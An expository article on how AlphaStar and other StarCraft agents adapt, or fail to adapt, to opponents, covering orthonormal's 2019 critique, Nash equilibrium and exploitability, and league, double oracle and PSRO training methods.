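# Strategic adaptation in evolved game agents, and its failure against unfamiliar opponents

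## Real-time strategy games and the 2019 argument about AlphaStar

Strategic adaptation in a competitive game means changing one's plan because of what the opponent is doing or could do next. Human players do much of this by thinking ahead. Some game-playing programs achieve something similar by training in a population whose members play one another. When a strategy becomes common in the population, strategies that beat it start to win and spread. The best-known example is AlphaStar, which the AI company DeepMind built for the video game StarCraft II and which reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, in 2019. That same year, a StarCraft follower who writes on the forum LessWrong as "orthonormal" argued that an agent trained this way never works out what an opponent could do in reply, and so has no good answer to a strategy that its training population never produced.

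### What happens in a game of StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy (RTS) game. *A Review of Real-Time Strategy Game AI* (Robertson and Watson, 2014) describes the genre as a simplified military simulation in which players gather resources, build a base and an army, and try to destroy the other side. Players act simultaneously, as fast as they can, instead of taking turns. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, explain that to win the one-on-one game, a player must collect minerals and gas, build the structures that produce units, amass an army, and eliminate all of the opponent's buildings. A game lasts from a few minutes to an hour.

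Most of the strategy is deciding what to spend resources on and when. Each player starts with a few workers, who gather the resources needed to make everything else. A new worker takes time to gather back the minerals it cost, so spending on workers and extra bases makes a player richer later but weaker now, while spending on soldiers does the reverse. Buildings unlock one another in a fixed tree, so early choices determine which units a player can produce much later. Players call the sequence of these choices a build order. They call long-term decisions about the economy, buildings and army composition macromanagement, or "macro", and the handling of individual units in a fight "micro".

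Players choose one of three sides, called races. *StarCraft* (Dor, 2024), a history of the original game, describes the Terrans as exiled humans with complex machinery, the Zerg as insect-like creatures that morph from larvae, and the Protoss as aliens with psychic powers and robots. The races share no units or buildings, so a plan that works against Protoss may be useless against Zerg.

A "fog of war" hides every part of the map where a player has no units, so players have to scout, which means sending a unit to see what the opponent is doing. In StarCraft, scouts usually look for buildings, because these show what units the opponent can make. For example, a Dark Shrine lets a Protoss player make Dark Templar, soldiers that the enemy cannot see without special detectors. An opponent who doesn't spot the shrine in time to build detectors may lose the game to a handful of these units. Dor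 writes that multiplayer StarCraft felt like a mind game, in which players had to "foresee" what the opponent was doing before choosing a course of action.

Scouting would matter less if one way of playing were simply the best, and none is. In 2014 a player called Vetiton posted a guide on the Team Liquid forum, *Starcraft Openings and Game Theory*, that sorts openings into three kinds. Aggressive openings attack early at the economy's expense. Greedy ones neglect defence to grow as fast as possible, and standard ones do some of both. Standard play holds off the early attack and comes out ahead, the early attack kills the greedy player, and the greedy player, left alone, slowly outgrows the standard one. Vetiton gave the first two advantages twice the weight of the last, which produces these payoffs for the player on the left:

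| | against aggressive | against standard | against greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| aggressive | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| standard | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| greedy | −2 | +1 | 0 |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. This game has one in which both players choose the aggressive opening 20% of the time, the standard 40% and the greedy 40%. Against that mixture, a standard opening scores an average of 0.2 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0, and the other two also average zero, so no opening beats it on average. The mixture is safe, but it doesn't exploit opponents' mistakes. It still averages zero against someone who always opens greedily, while a player who notices the habit and attacks early scores 2 every game.

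Vetiton compared the model with 101 replays of strong Zerg players facing each other and found that it fitted the frequencies of the openings fairly well. The categories are crude, though. Another player objected in the thread that the guide's timing rule counts some extremely aggressive openings as standard. Tavares, Azpúrua and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern among computer players in *Rock, Paper, StarCraft*, which used programs from a StarCraft tournament as the available strategies. A player could do better by leaving the equilibrium when the opponent chose badly. These analyses treat the opening as a blind choice, but a player who scouts well can choose, or at least adjust, after seeing part of what the opponent is doing.

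### Policies, self-play and the league

An agent like AlphaStar is at bottom a policy, meaning a rule that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. The rule here is a large neural network. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the paper that DeepMind published in *Nature* in October 2019, write it as

π_θ(a_t | s_t, z) = P[a_t | s_t, z]

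where a_t is the action at time t, s_t is everything the agent has observed and done since the game began, and θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The symbol z is an optional summary of a human strategy, such as the first 20 units and buildings of a build order, which the agent can receive as an instruction. In its rated games against people AlphaStar played without one.

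Whatever a scout has seen is part of s_t, so the design allows the agent to react to it, but whether it does depends on what the network learned in training. The network maps observations directly to an action and does not simulate the game forward from a candidate move, as a chess program does. Vinyals and colleagues call this approach "model free" and say that it avoids the trouble search methods have when their model of the game is imperfect.

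The network first learned by imitation, predicting what people did in 971,000 recorded games, and this alone made it better than 84% of human players. It then trained by reinforcement learning. The agent played whole games, receiving +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and an algorithm adjusted the parameters to make actions that led to good results more probable.

The agent needs opponents for this, and the obvious choice is copies of itself, a method called self-play. But an agent trained this way can forget how to beat its earlier versions. DeepMind illustrated the problem with rock-paper-scissors in the blog post that accompanied its paper *AlphaStar* (2019): an agent that favours rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, improving against its latest self each time without getting better overall. One remedy is to keep the old versions and play against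 them too. DeepMind found that this was still not enough for StarCraft II, so it used a league, a population of current and saved agents that play one another. Some members, called exploiters, train to find weaknesses in other agents instead of trying to be strong overall. DeepMind compares them to a friend who helps a player practise by attacking the player's weak spots. Over the 44 days of training, the league grew to almost 900 distinct players.

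### In what sense the agents evolve

Orthonormal speaks of agents "evolving together", which can refer to two rather different procedures. An evolutionary algorithm in the strict sense keeps a population of candidates, scores them, and replaces the worst with randomly altered copies of the best. The population improves through mutation and selection, and no candidate needs to learn during its lifetime. *NeuroPAL* (O'Connor, Lee and Parker, 2025) uses an algorithm of this kind, called NEAT, to evolve networks for the macro side of the older game, StarCraft: Brood War. NEAT mutates both the strengths of a network's connections and its wiring. To save computing, *NeuroPAL* alternates frequent rough training with periodic accurate evaluation. Its test scenario is a single race on a fixed map.

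AlphaStar's networks learn by gradient, which means that after each batch of games, training calculates the direction in which to adjust every parameter. In *AlphaStar: An Evolutionary Computation Perspective*, Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius (2019) nevertheless interpret the system as an evolutionary algorithm. According to them, the January 2019 version added selection on top of gradient learning: a winning network's parameters overwrote a loser's, and the loser also received a slightly mutated copy of the winner's training settings. They call this Lamarckian because the copy inherits what its parent had learned, and competitive co-evolution because an agent's fitness depends on which other agents are present.

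The system in the *Nature* paper is further from biology. It has one main agent per race, which learns throughout training, and the league regularly saves frozen copies of it as new opponents. Only exploiters return to the starting parameters. When one strategy replaces another here, the same network has usually drifted from the first to the second because the first kept losing. DeepMind's *AlphaStar: Mastering the Real-Time Strategy Game StarCraft II* (2019), which announced the January version, gives an example of turnover in that earlier league. Early on, the agents favoured risky rushes, such as a quick attack with Photon Cannons, a defensive building used offensively. These later gave way to other strategies, such as building a larger economy with extra workers. The difference between the two procedures matters little for orthonormal's purposes, because in both the pressure to change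 comes from games won and lost.

### Orthonormal's argument

DeepMind entered the finished agents on Battle.net, the game's official server, under anonymous accounts. They reached Grandmaster level with all three races, and Vinyals and colleagues place them above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Two years earlier, "StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning" (2017) had reported that even amateurs could beat the best StarCraft programs.

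A few days after the paper appeared, orthonormal (2019), in *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress*, called this "very impressive, and yet less impressive than it sounds" (RL is reinforcement learning, and AGI artificial general intelligence). The praise is specific. To learn at all in so large a game, AlphaStar had to acquire concepts on the level of "construct this building" or "stay out of that unit's range", where a cruder learner would have had only clicks and key presses. Its control of units was fantastic, and it carried out a few solid builds per race at Grandmaster level. What orthonormal missed in the replays was strategy. They did not look creative, or especially reactive to what the opponent was doing. The explanation offered for this comes down to five claims:

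1. The agent has no representation of the thought "if I did X, they could do Y", and so it cannot choose a better plan, X′, on the strength of that thought.
2. Counters arise only through turnover in the population. If some agent evolves to try Y, agents that play X′ replace the agents that play X.
3. To explore as much of the tree of viable strategies as humans do, this process could take more computing than even DeepMind could afford.
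4. Hence AlphaStar has no decent response to strategies that it did not evolve.
5. It is also poor at building up a decision tree of the form "if I scout this, I do that".

A person can work out that a greedy opening would lose to an early attack, and add a few defenders, without first losing a game. In a league, some agent has to discover the attack and execute it well enough to win. The agents that play the greedy opening then have to lose to it many times before the defended version takes hold.

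Claim 1 concerns what goes on inside the network, and it allows for a good deal of competence on the outside. The post grants that training could yield an agent with the same policy as one that had reasoned its way there, only "via a very expensive process" of weeding out inferior strategies at each step down the tree of move and countermove. In the discussion below the post, orthonormal also accepted that reinforcement learning might in principle produce a general causal reasoner, and held that with current architectures the cost would be prohibitive. (The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had objected there that causal reasoning is just another type of computation, which training could find.)

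Claims 1 and 2 do not imply claim 4 without claim 3. A population that had met every viable strategy would have a counter to each, with or without foresight, and claim 3 rules this out. Orthonormal did not estimate how much training it would take to meet every strategy, but there is reason to expect a large amount. Suppose, for illustration, that a game has ten strategic decision points for each player, with three sensible options at each. Each player then has 3^10, or about 59,000, possible plans, and the two players together have 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible courses of play. Many of these courses are similar, so a network that generalises will not need to visit each one. Claim 3 therefore depends largely on how far the network generalises.

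The post's main example of claim 1 is building placement. The position of any one building hardly matters, but the layout of the whole base matters a great deal during an attack, so an agent that learns from wins and losses gets little guidance about each placement. In one game, AlphaStar, playing Terran, trapped its own new units behind its factories. Terran factories can fly out of the way, but AlphaStar destroyed one and began rebuilding it in the same place before the units could get out. Readers later traced the replay to the version that DeepMind had tested midway through training.

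The complaint in claim 5 is about whether AlphaStar changes its plan in response to what it sees, not whether it scouts at all. One commenter first wrote that the agent looked only at units, never at buildings, but retracted this after two members of the AlphaStar project showed counterexamples on a StarCraft talk show.

Orthonormal thought that a weakness here would spread through the whole league. High-level Zerg play depends heavily on scouting and reacting to what is found. Zerg agents that cannot do this do better by attacking early, so the league's Zerg play became a set of predictable rushes, which are easy to stop when expected. The Terran and Protoss agents therefore never practised against a Zerg that plays well in the late game. If this is right, AlphaStar's Terran and Protoss should do worse against human Zerg players than against the other two races, and orthonormal reported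 that they did.

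## What counts as adaptation, and when a player can do without it

Orthonormal's complaint that AlphaStar does not adapt conflates several failings. An agent may have no answer to a strategy because it never trained against it. It may have an answer but detect the strategy too late to use it. Or the same trick may work against it ten games in a row because it retains nothing from one game to the next. Failing to adapt is not always a fault, because game theory describes strategies that ignore who the opponent is and still at least break even in a fair game.

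### Five abilities that can come apart

An agent has coverage of a strategy if it faced that strategy, or one close to it, in training and learned a counter. It can have coverage without reacting to anything during a game. Suppose early attacks were so common in an agent's training that it now builds extra defenders in every game. It has coverage of the early attack even though it never scouts or changes its habits. An opponent who works this out can skip the attack and grow faster at no risk, since the agent does nothing to punish players who leave themselves undefended.

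In-game adaptation means changing plan during a game because of what the opponent visibly does. *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft* (Gehring, Ju and colleagues, 2018) isolated this ability in a StarCraft: Brood War program that could choose among 25 hand-written build orders. Every five seconds, a network estimated each build order's chance of winning from the program's observations, and the program switched if another build's estimate was at least one percentage point higher. Switching normally began only after six minutes, because at the start the program had no information about its opponent except the race. The researchers stopped all players from learning between games, so any improvement had to come from changes within a game.

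The program won 79% of its games against the opponents it had trained with when it could not switch, and 88 or 89% when it could, depending on the version of the network. Against two programs kept for testing, switching raised its win rate from 39% to around 60% and from 56% to around 71%. In-game adaptation can therefore help against opponents that training covered poorly, although these two were not wholly unfamiliar, since the list of opponents includes other versions of both. A program like this can also be easy to exploit, because someone who learned what triggers each switch could provoke the wrong one and do so again in the next game.

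Between-game adaptation means changing strategy from one game to the next against the same opponent. AIUR, another Brood War program, has six openings and chooses among them based on its past results. *AIIDE 2018 what AIUR learned* breaks down, by opponent, AIUR's records from an annual tournament for StarCraft programs. Against a program called LetaBot, AIUR settled on expanding early, which it did in 69 of 102 games, winning 71% of them. Against WillyT it preferred a quick attack with Dark Templar, which won 74% of the time. A program could learn this way without scouting, because it needs to know only who it is playing and who won.

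An adaptive player needs a good strategy to switch to. AIUR tried all six openings against CherryPi and won two games in 100. *Strategic Reasoning in Digital Zero-Sum Games* (Tavares, 2017) reports a similar limit for MegaBot, which chose among three existing programs. MegaBot did better than any of the three alone, but could improve no further because none of them could beat the strongest competitors.

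A strong program can do fairly well without learning between games. Čertický, Churchill and colleagues report in *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software* that a program called Iron, which did not learn this way, led for most of the 2017 edition of the same tournament. Its win rate slowly fell, and two programs that did learn overtook it near round 85 of 110. Iron still finished third, winning 81.5% of its games to the winner's 83.1%.

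A strategy has low exploitability if even the opponent best able to counter it cannot gain much. The equilibrium mixture in Vetiton's model of openings has low exploitability, though it does not exploit mistakes. A player can read the proportions off a table and use them without practising, observing the opponent or remembering earlier games.

Exploiting a weak opponent means using its mistakes to win more than one would against sound play. *TStarBots* (2018) describes a StarCraft II program, TStarBot1, that usually attacked at once with Zerglings, which are cheap, fast Zerg soldiers. It always beat a related program, TStarBot2, without adapting to it, because TStarBot2 happened to have no defence against an early attack. Human players who worked out that TStarBot1 favoured this attack beat it consistently.

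### What an equilibrium guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, set out the standard definitions for such games. Write v(x, y) for the first player's average result when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses y. The second player's result is then −v(x, y). The best response to x is the strategy that holds the first player to the lowest result:

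b(x) = argmin_y v(x, y)

where argmin_y picks out the y that makes the quantity smallest. In this notation, two strategies x\* and y\* form a Nash equilibrium if:

v(x, y\*) ≤ v(x\*, y\*) ≤ v(x\*, y)  for every x and every y

The middle term is the value of the game, v\*, which is the same in every equilibrium. The exploitability of a strategy x is the gap between this value and what x earns against its best response:

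δ(x) = v\* − v(x, b(x))

An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 0 because of the right-hand inequality. If some strategy y held x\* below v\*, the second player would gain by switching to it, so the pair would not be an equilibrium. Here y can be any strategy the rules permit, including one nobody has tried, so a player with a true equilibrium strategy gets at least the value of the game, on average, against opponents unlike any it has met. This also holds if the opponent's strategy comes from a different equilibrium. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) notes that in two-player zero-sum games, strategies from two equilibria still form an equilibrium when combined, which is not true of games in general.

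When two StarCraft players choose the same race on a symmetrical map, the game's value is an even result. An equilibrium player would at least break even on average against any opponent, without knowing anything about them. Failing to adapt to the individual opponent is therefore not in itself a defect.

Equilibrium play does give up possible winnings. Timbers and colleagues trained a poor player at Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game with six cards. A near-equilibrium player beat it by 0.72 units a game, where by their figures a best response would have won about 2.4. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger gap among 43 programs that played matches of 1,000 throws. A player who throws at random averages zero, while a program called Greenberg, which predicts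 the opponent's next throw from the history of the match, averaged a gain of 288 a match. None of the other programs beat Greenberg by more than about 4 on average, so it exploited others while being hard to exploit, at least against these programs. An opponent built to beat it might do better, because when the researchers trained such opponents for each program, they usually found larger weaknesses than the existing programs had revealed.

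In richer games, an equilibrium player can also beat weak opponents heavily. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play randomly, and every throw does equally well against it, so the opponent cannot make a mistake. Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, gives players many ways to make mistakes. DeepNash, the subject of *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained only to approach an equilibrium, yet it won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing programs. Mistakes also matter in StarCraft, where a player who forgets to build workers will be worse off against almost anyone.

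### Why an equilibrium player still has to scout

An equilibrium player would still need to respond to what its scouts find. Timbers and colleagues define a policy as the probability of each action in every information state, meaning every situation the player can distinguish by what it has observed. A full strategy for StarCraft would thus include what to do if the scout finds a Dark Shrine, finds none, or is lost before it arrives. The player can follow the same strategy in every game and still act differently depending on what it sees.

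If a player found the shrine and still built no detectors, opponents could gain by making Dark Templar every game, so the player's policy would not be an equilibrium. A player who always built detectors would survive this attack but waste resources in games without Dark Templar. A player using an equilibrium policy therefore does not need to learn about the individual opponent, but must still react well to whatever that opponent is building.

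Nobody has computed such a strategy for StarCraft. Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, already has 3.19 × 10^14 decision points (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*). *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues) estimates that StarCraft II has about 10^26 possible actions at each time step and tens of thousands of steps in a game.

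Researchers cannot calculate the exploitability of a StarCraft agent exactly either, but they can look for an opponent that beats it. They freeze the agent and train a challenger against it, which is an ordinary learning problem because only one player is learning. The agent's exploitability is at least as large as the challenger's gain. In two small games where exploitability could be calculated exactly, Timbers and colleagues found between 86% and nearly 100% of it. In a larger poker game, their method found only 69% of the exploitability of a player who always calls, so a search that finds little does not prove that an agent is hard to exploit.

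People can also search for an agent's weaknesses. Huang and colleagues asked three professionals to play 20 games each against ROA-Star, their 2023 successor to AlphaStar, and encouraged them to try different strategies. ROA-Star led at first and lost ground as the players learned about it, but it still won 10, 12 and 10 of its 20 games against them. This is encouraging evidence of low exploitability, although 20 games is a short search and all were played on one map.

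Exploitability also has a limitation as a measure of skill. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are as exploitable as possible, but the first is far better. They suggest also measuring how much training a challenger needs before it starts winning. By that standard, a trick that beats AlphaStar would be weak evidence about its strength unless the trick were also easy to find.

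### An equilibrium that leaves out a strategy

The guarantee holds for an equilibrium of the whole game. An agent's designers may have found an equilibrium only among the strategies that they, or the agent's training opponents, happened to know. A small example shows the difference. Imagine an RTS game with three known strategies, in which a win scores +1, a loss −1, and a meeting of two identical strategies 0. A rush beats economy, economy beats defence, and defence beats a rush. Against a player who chooses each a third of the time, every strategy wins once for each time it loses:

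- rush: (0 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 0
- economy: (−1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0
- defence: (1 − 1 + 0) / 3 = 0

The equal mixture has an exploitability of 0, and no amount of further play with these three strategies will reveal a weakness in it.

Now somebody thinks of sneaking up to the enemy base and building attack towers out of sight. The towers beat economy and defence, but the plan loses to a rush because it leaves no army at home. The complete payoffs for the player on the left are:

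| | against rush | against economy | against defence | against towers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rush | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| economy | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| defence | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| towers | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Against the old mixture, the tower attack scores (−1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = +1/3, winning two games in three. The larger game still has a value of 0 because both players have the same options, so the old mixture now has an exploitability of 1/3. The new equilibrium plays rush, defence and towers a third of the time each. Those three strategies average zero against it, while economy averages −1/3. Economy is no longer played because towers do at least as well against every strategy and better against some.

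The old mixture has not changed, and the rules always allowed hidden towers. The mixture was an equilibrium of the three-strategy game but never of the four-strategy game. The first calculation could not have shown whether it would remain an equilibrium once the towers were included, because an equilibrium among known strategies gives no information about unknown ones. If the towers had also lost to defence, they would have scored −1/3 against the old mixture, which would then have remained an equilibrium.

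The different kinds of adaptation could each help in this example. A player who keeps losing to towers could rush more often in later games against that opponent. A player whose scout finds the towers half-built might still have time to change plan. Training against tower attacks would give an agent coverage and move it towards the new mixture, but only if some training opponent had already discovered such attacks.

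Economists and computer scientists routinely face this problem when they simulate games too large to solve. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) explains that their results are relative to the strategies they chose to include, though adding more strategies brings the analysis closer to the full game. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) notes that as the set of strategies grows, the best combination available in it can only get closer to an equilibrium of the full game. However, an analyst who does not know the full game may have no way to identify that combination. Analysts can test a supposed equilibrium by having a learning program search a wider range of strategies for one that earns more against it, as *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2016) did for simulated market trading.

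Such checks can reveal very large gaps. Designers of programs for no-limit poker, where players choose the size of their bets, used to shrink the game by treating similar hands as identical or by allowing only a few bet sizes, and then look for an equilibrium of the smaller game. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) tested the results with an opponent free to look for weaknesses. The programs that grouped hands lost more than three big blinds a hand to their worst-case opponent, the big blind being the larger of the two compulsory bets. Folding every hand would have lost an average of only 0.75. The programs that did worse than folding included the second and third best in that year's main computer poker competition, so ordinary opponents had evidently not found the gaps. Tavares warns that an equilibrium among a set of StarCraft programs likewise loses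 its guarantee as soon as an opponent is free to give its own orders to its units.

### Three hard cases

The limit poker strategy that Bowling and colleagues computed is about as close to a true equilibrium as anyone could check by playing. If an opponent played the best response to it at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, the results would probably still not show with 95% confidence that the strategy was imperfect. Its exploitability is less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand. The strategy plays the same way against a champion and a beginner, so it has no between-game adaptation. Its safety does not depend on exposure to many opponents, because the researchers confirmed it by calculating the worst case over the whole game.

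Whether the poker strategy adapts within a hand is less obvious. A useful test is whether an agent would have acted differently had it seen its opponent do something else. The poker strategy passes this test, because it folds some hands after a raise that it would otherwise have played on. The instruction to fold was there from the start, but if that ruled out adaptation, no fixed policy could ever adapt, and an agent that builds detectors on seeing a Dark Shrine would be classed with one that carries on regardless. By the same test, AlphaStar might adapt within a game, even though its network's parameters stay fixed.

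Against a predictable opponent, a player may need only one all-purpose build, even though relying on one looks like a failure to adapt. In *Learning Macromanagement in StarCraft from Replays using Deep Learning* (2017), a program that always made the same scripted attack won every game against StarCraft's built-in Terran player. When a network that had learned from human games chose the builds instead, with some randomness, the win rate fell to 68%. The network's builds were more varied, but variety alone does not count as adaptation.

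Against opponents who can choose freely, a single build is safe only if nothing beats it, and in the four-strategy example every strategy loses to at least one other. A player with a high average win rate can still lose almost every game against a particular opponent. Huang and colleagues trained their own copy of AlphaStar for ten days and tested it against every agent from its own league and ROA-Star's. It won 70% of its games on average, but only 1% against the opponent it did worst against. ROA-Star won 84% on average and 44% against the opponent it did worst against.

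The last case is an agent that reacts to enemy units but never to buildings, which one reader of orthonormal's post at first accused AlphaStar of being. Such an agent adapts during a game, for instance by building weapons that can hit aircraft after it meets them. But it adapts late, and it may not adapt at all to Dark Templar, which it cannot see without detectors. *A Bayesian Model for Plan Recognition in RTS Games applied to StarCraft* (2011) proposes a better use of scouting, in which a program estimates all of the opponent's buildings from the ones it has seen and chooses its own build accordingly. Early evidence can also mislead. The same paper mentions professionals who start collecting gas early, as if for advanced units, and then attack at once with basic ones. An agent that waited to see units would not be misled, but it might have little time to respond to the attack.

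Any claim about whether an agent adapts within a game should therefore specify what the agent reacts to and how soon. Huang and colleagues, judging from the replays DeepMind released, say that AlphaStar rarely scouts effectively and that this makes it fragile to uncommon strategies such as an early Photon Cannon attack. AlphaStar could also lose these games through a lack of coverage, meaning that it has no counter to the attack. One could tell the two explanations apart by checking how well AlphaStar defended when it saw the cannons in time, since a poor defence in those games would suggest a missing counter rather than poor scouting.

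## How a league finds counter-strategies without foresight

An agent trained in a league usually has a counter to a strategy because some other agent used that strategy against it. The strategies covered in AlphaStar's training therefore depended on how the league produced new opponents and chose among old ones. The league builds on three older procedures: fictitious play, double oracle and policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Each works towards an equilibrium by repeatedly adding replies to the players' existing strategies, and none requires a player to think ahead.

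### Fictitious play and double oracle

In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, a player counts how often the opponent has used each strategy and plays the best response to that mix. In the earlier example without the towers, rush beats economy, economy beats defence and defence beats rush. If an agent plays against its own history, and that history holds one rush, it adds a defence. Against one rush and one defence, defence scores +1/2 on average, economy 0 and rush −1/2, so the agent adds another defence. Economy and defence are then tied. After a third defence, economy scores +1/2 and defence +1/4, so the agent switches to economy. The switching never ends, but each strategy's share of the history approaches a third, which is the equilibrium. An agent that responded only to its latest version would cycle through the three strategies forever.

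Double oracle keeps a short list of strategies for each player instead of a full history. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey of these methods, trace it to a 2003 paper on planning. An "oracle" here is any procedure that returns a best response. Each round has three steps:

1. Find an equilibrium of the small game in which the players may use only the strategies on their lists.
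2. For each player, search the whole game for the best response to the other's equilibrium mixture.
3. If neither response gains anything, stop. Otherwise add the responses to the lists and start again.

In the four-strategy game, towers beat economy and defence but lose to a rush. Both players start the procedure with only a rush in their lists, and the lists stay identical.

| Round | Strategies on the list | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response in the full game | Gain |
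|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rush | rush | defence | +1 |
| 2 | rush, defence | defence | economy (tied with towers) | +1 |
| 3 | rush, defence, economy | a third each | towers | +1/3 |
| 4 | all four | rush, defence, towers: a third each | nothing better | 0 |

The procedure stops in round 4 at the true equilibrium. If it had broken the tie in round 2 in favor of towers, it would have stopped a round earlier at the same equilibrium, without examining economy. Double oracle is attractive for large games because it can skip strategies like this, although in the worst case it has to list every one.

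If step 2 uses a learner instead of an exact search, and the learner can carry out a rush, an economic opening or a defence but never a working tower attack, rounds 1 and 2 go as before. In round 3 the learner tries everything it can do against the equal mixture, and nothing scores above 0, so the procedure stops with a third each on rush, economy and defence. The measured exploitability is 0 but the true figure is 1/3, and the record of the run looks just like that of a successful one. Bighashdel and colleagues report that this kind of result is called a "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium, meaning that the search found nothing better with the computing available.

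### Replacing the exact search with learning

In a game like StarCraft, an approximate search is the only option. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed PSRO for such games. The strategies on its lists are whole policies, usually neural networks, and it works like this:

1. Give each player one policy that acts at random.
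2. Play the listed policies against one another and record the average results in a table.
3. Choose a mixture over each player's list, such as an equilibrium of the game in the table.
4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the lists and return to step 2.

The opponents stay fixed during step 4, and the mixture chosen in step 3 determines how PSRO behaves. Equal weight on all earlier policies reproduces fictitious play, and an equilibrium mixture reproduces double oracle. Putting all the weight on the opponent's latest policy produces the endless chase. Some versions replace the reinforcement learning in step 4 with search or evolutionary algorithms, and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) generates the policies with large language models.

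Bighashdel and colleagues explain that PSRO with equilibrium mixtures will reach an equilibrium of any finite game, given enough rounds, as long as the training step has some chance of finding a profitable new strategy whenever one exists. The learner that cannot manage a tower attack does not meet this condition.

Vinyals and colleagues describe how a similar failure could arise in StarCraft. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will lose more often if it starts building aircraft, which it doesn't yet know how to use. To learn what a good air attack can do, it would have to perform a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps, which random variation is very unlikely to produce. Rewards for winning will push the agent away from aircraft long before it learns this. A person might accept the early losses because they can foresee how aircraft will become useful.

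A learner that trains only against the current equilibrium gets no practice in parts of the game that equilibrium play never reaches. Lanctot and colleagues therefore also tried mixtures that give every policy already on the list some minimum probability. This keeps the learner in practice against strategies that currently look bad, but it doesn't help with strategies that haven't been discovered yet.

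### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar's league trained twelve agents at once: a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. The three kinds of agent differed in whom they played, when the league saved a frozen copy as a new opponent, and whether they then went back to the starting network, the one that had learned by imitating people:

| | Opponents | When the league saves a copy | Return to the starting network |
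|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 35% self-play; 50% all past players; 15% past main agents they can no longer beat, and past main exploiters | every 2 billion steps | never |
| Main exploiters | current main agents, or sometimes earlier versions if the exploiter wins under 20% of its games | after beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | after every copy |
| League exploiters | all past players | after beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance after each copy |

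A main exploiter only has to beat the current main agents, so it can specialise in an attack that would fail against any other opponent. Once the league has saved that attack, the exploiter starts over and may find a different one. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat.

When an agent plays past players, the league chooses harder opponents more often. If x_B is the agent's chance of beating opponent B, the probability of drawing B is

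P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C), with f(x) = (1 − x)^p

where the sum covers all the candidates and a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Suppose an agent beats three past players in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. With p = 1 the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, so it plays them in 7%, 36% and 57% of these games. With p = 2 the hardest opponent's share rises to 71%. An opponent that the agent always beats has a weight of zero. The aim is for the agent to beat everyone in the league, not just to have a high average.

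Main exploiters and struggling main agents use f(x) = x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents near their own level. This helps because a beginner who loses every game learns little about which actions were good. In the same example, the evenly matched opponent would get half the games.

The league also relied heavily on human play. In some games, a main agent received a summary of a human strategy and earned extra reward for following it. Training also penalized agents whenever their choices differed from those of the network trained to imitate people. According to DeepMind's blog post on the *Nature* paper, even a diverse league would have had "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies without prior knowledge.

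### What the exploiters and the human games contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this design separately, in shorter runs on one map with Protoss on both sides. They measured strength by Elo, a rating calculated from game results, and set the rating of a program that never acts to zero. A league of main agents alone produced a main agent rated 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

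The exploiters made a larger difference to relative population performance, the expected result when two whole leagues play each other, each using its equilibrium mixture of agents. This rose from 6% to 35% with main exploiters and to 62% with both kinds of exploiter. Some of the increase may come from having more specialists to choose from, since the exploiters are also members of the league. The measure also uses only opponents produced in training, so a strategy missing from every league would not affect it.

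Another experiment, with no exploiters, compared ways of choosing opponents:

| Opponents during training | Elo | Lowest win rate against own past versions, averaged over time |
|---|---|---|
| all past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| current version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| half self-play, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

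Self-play alone produces a strong agent that loses more often than it wins against at least one of its earlier versions. Training only against earlier versions prevents this but slows learning. Combining the two methods avoids both problems.

In the full league, the main agents mostly improved without cycling. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles among the Protoss players, trios in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games. They found around 3 million cycles that included an exploiter, but only around 200 among main agents alone. The main exploiters also did worse as training went on, which suggests that the main agents became harder to exploit, at least for exploiters that started from human play and had a few billion steps to find a weakness.

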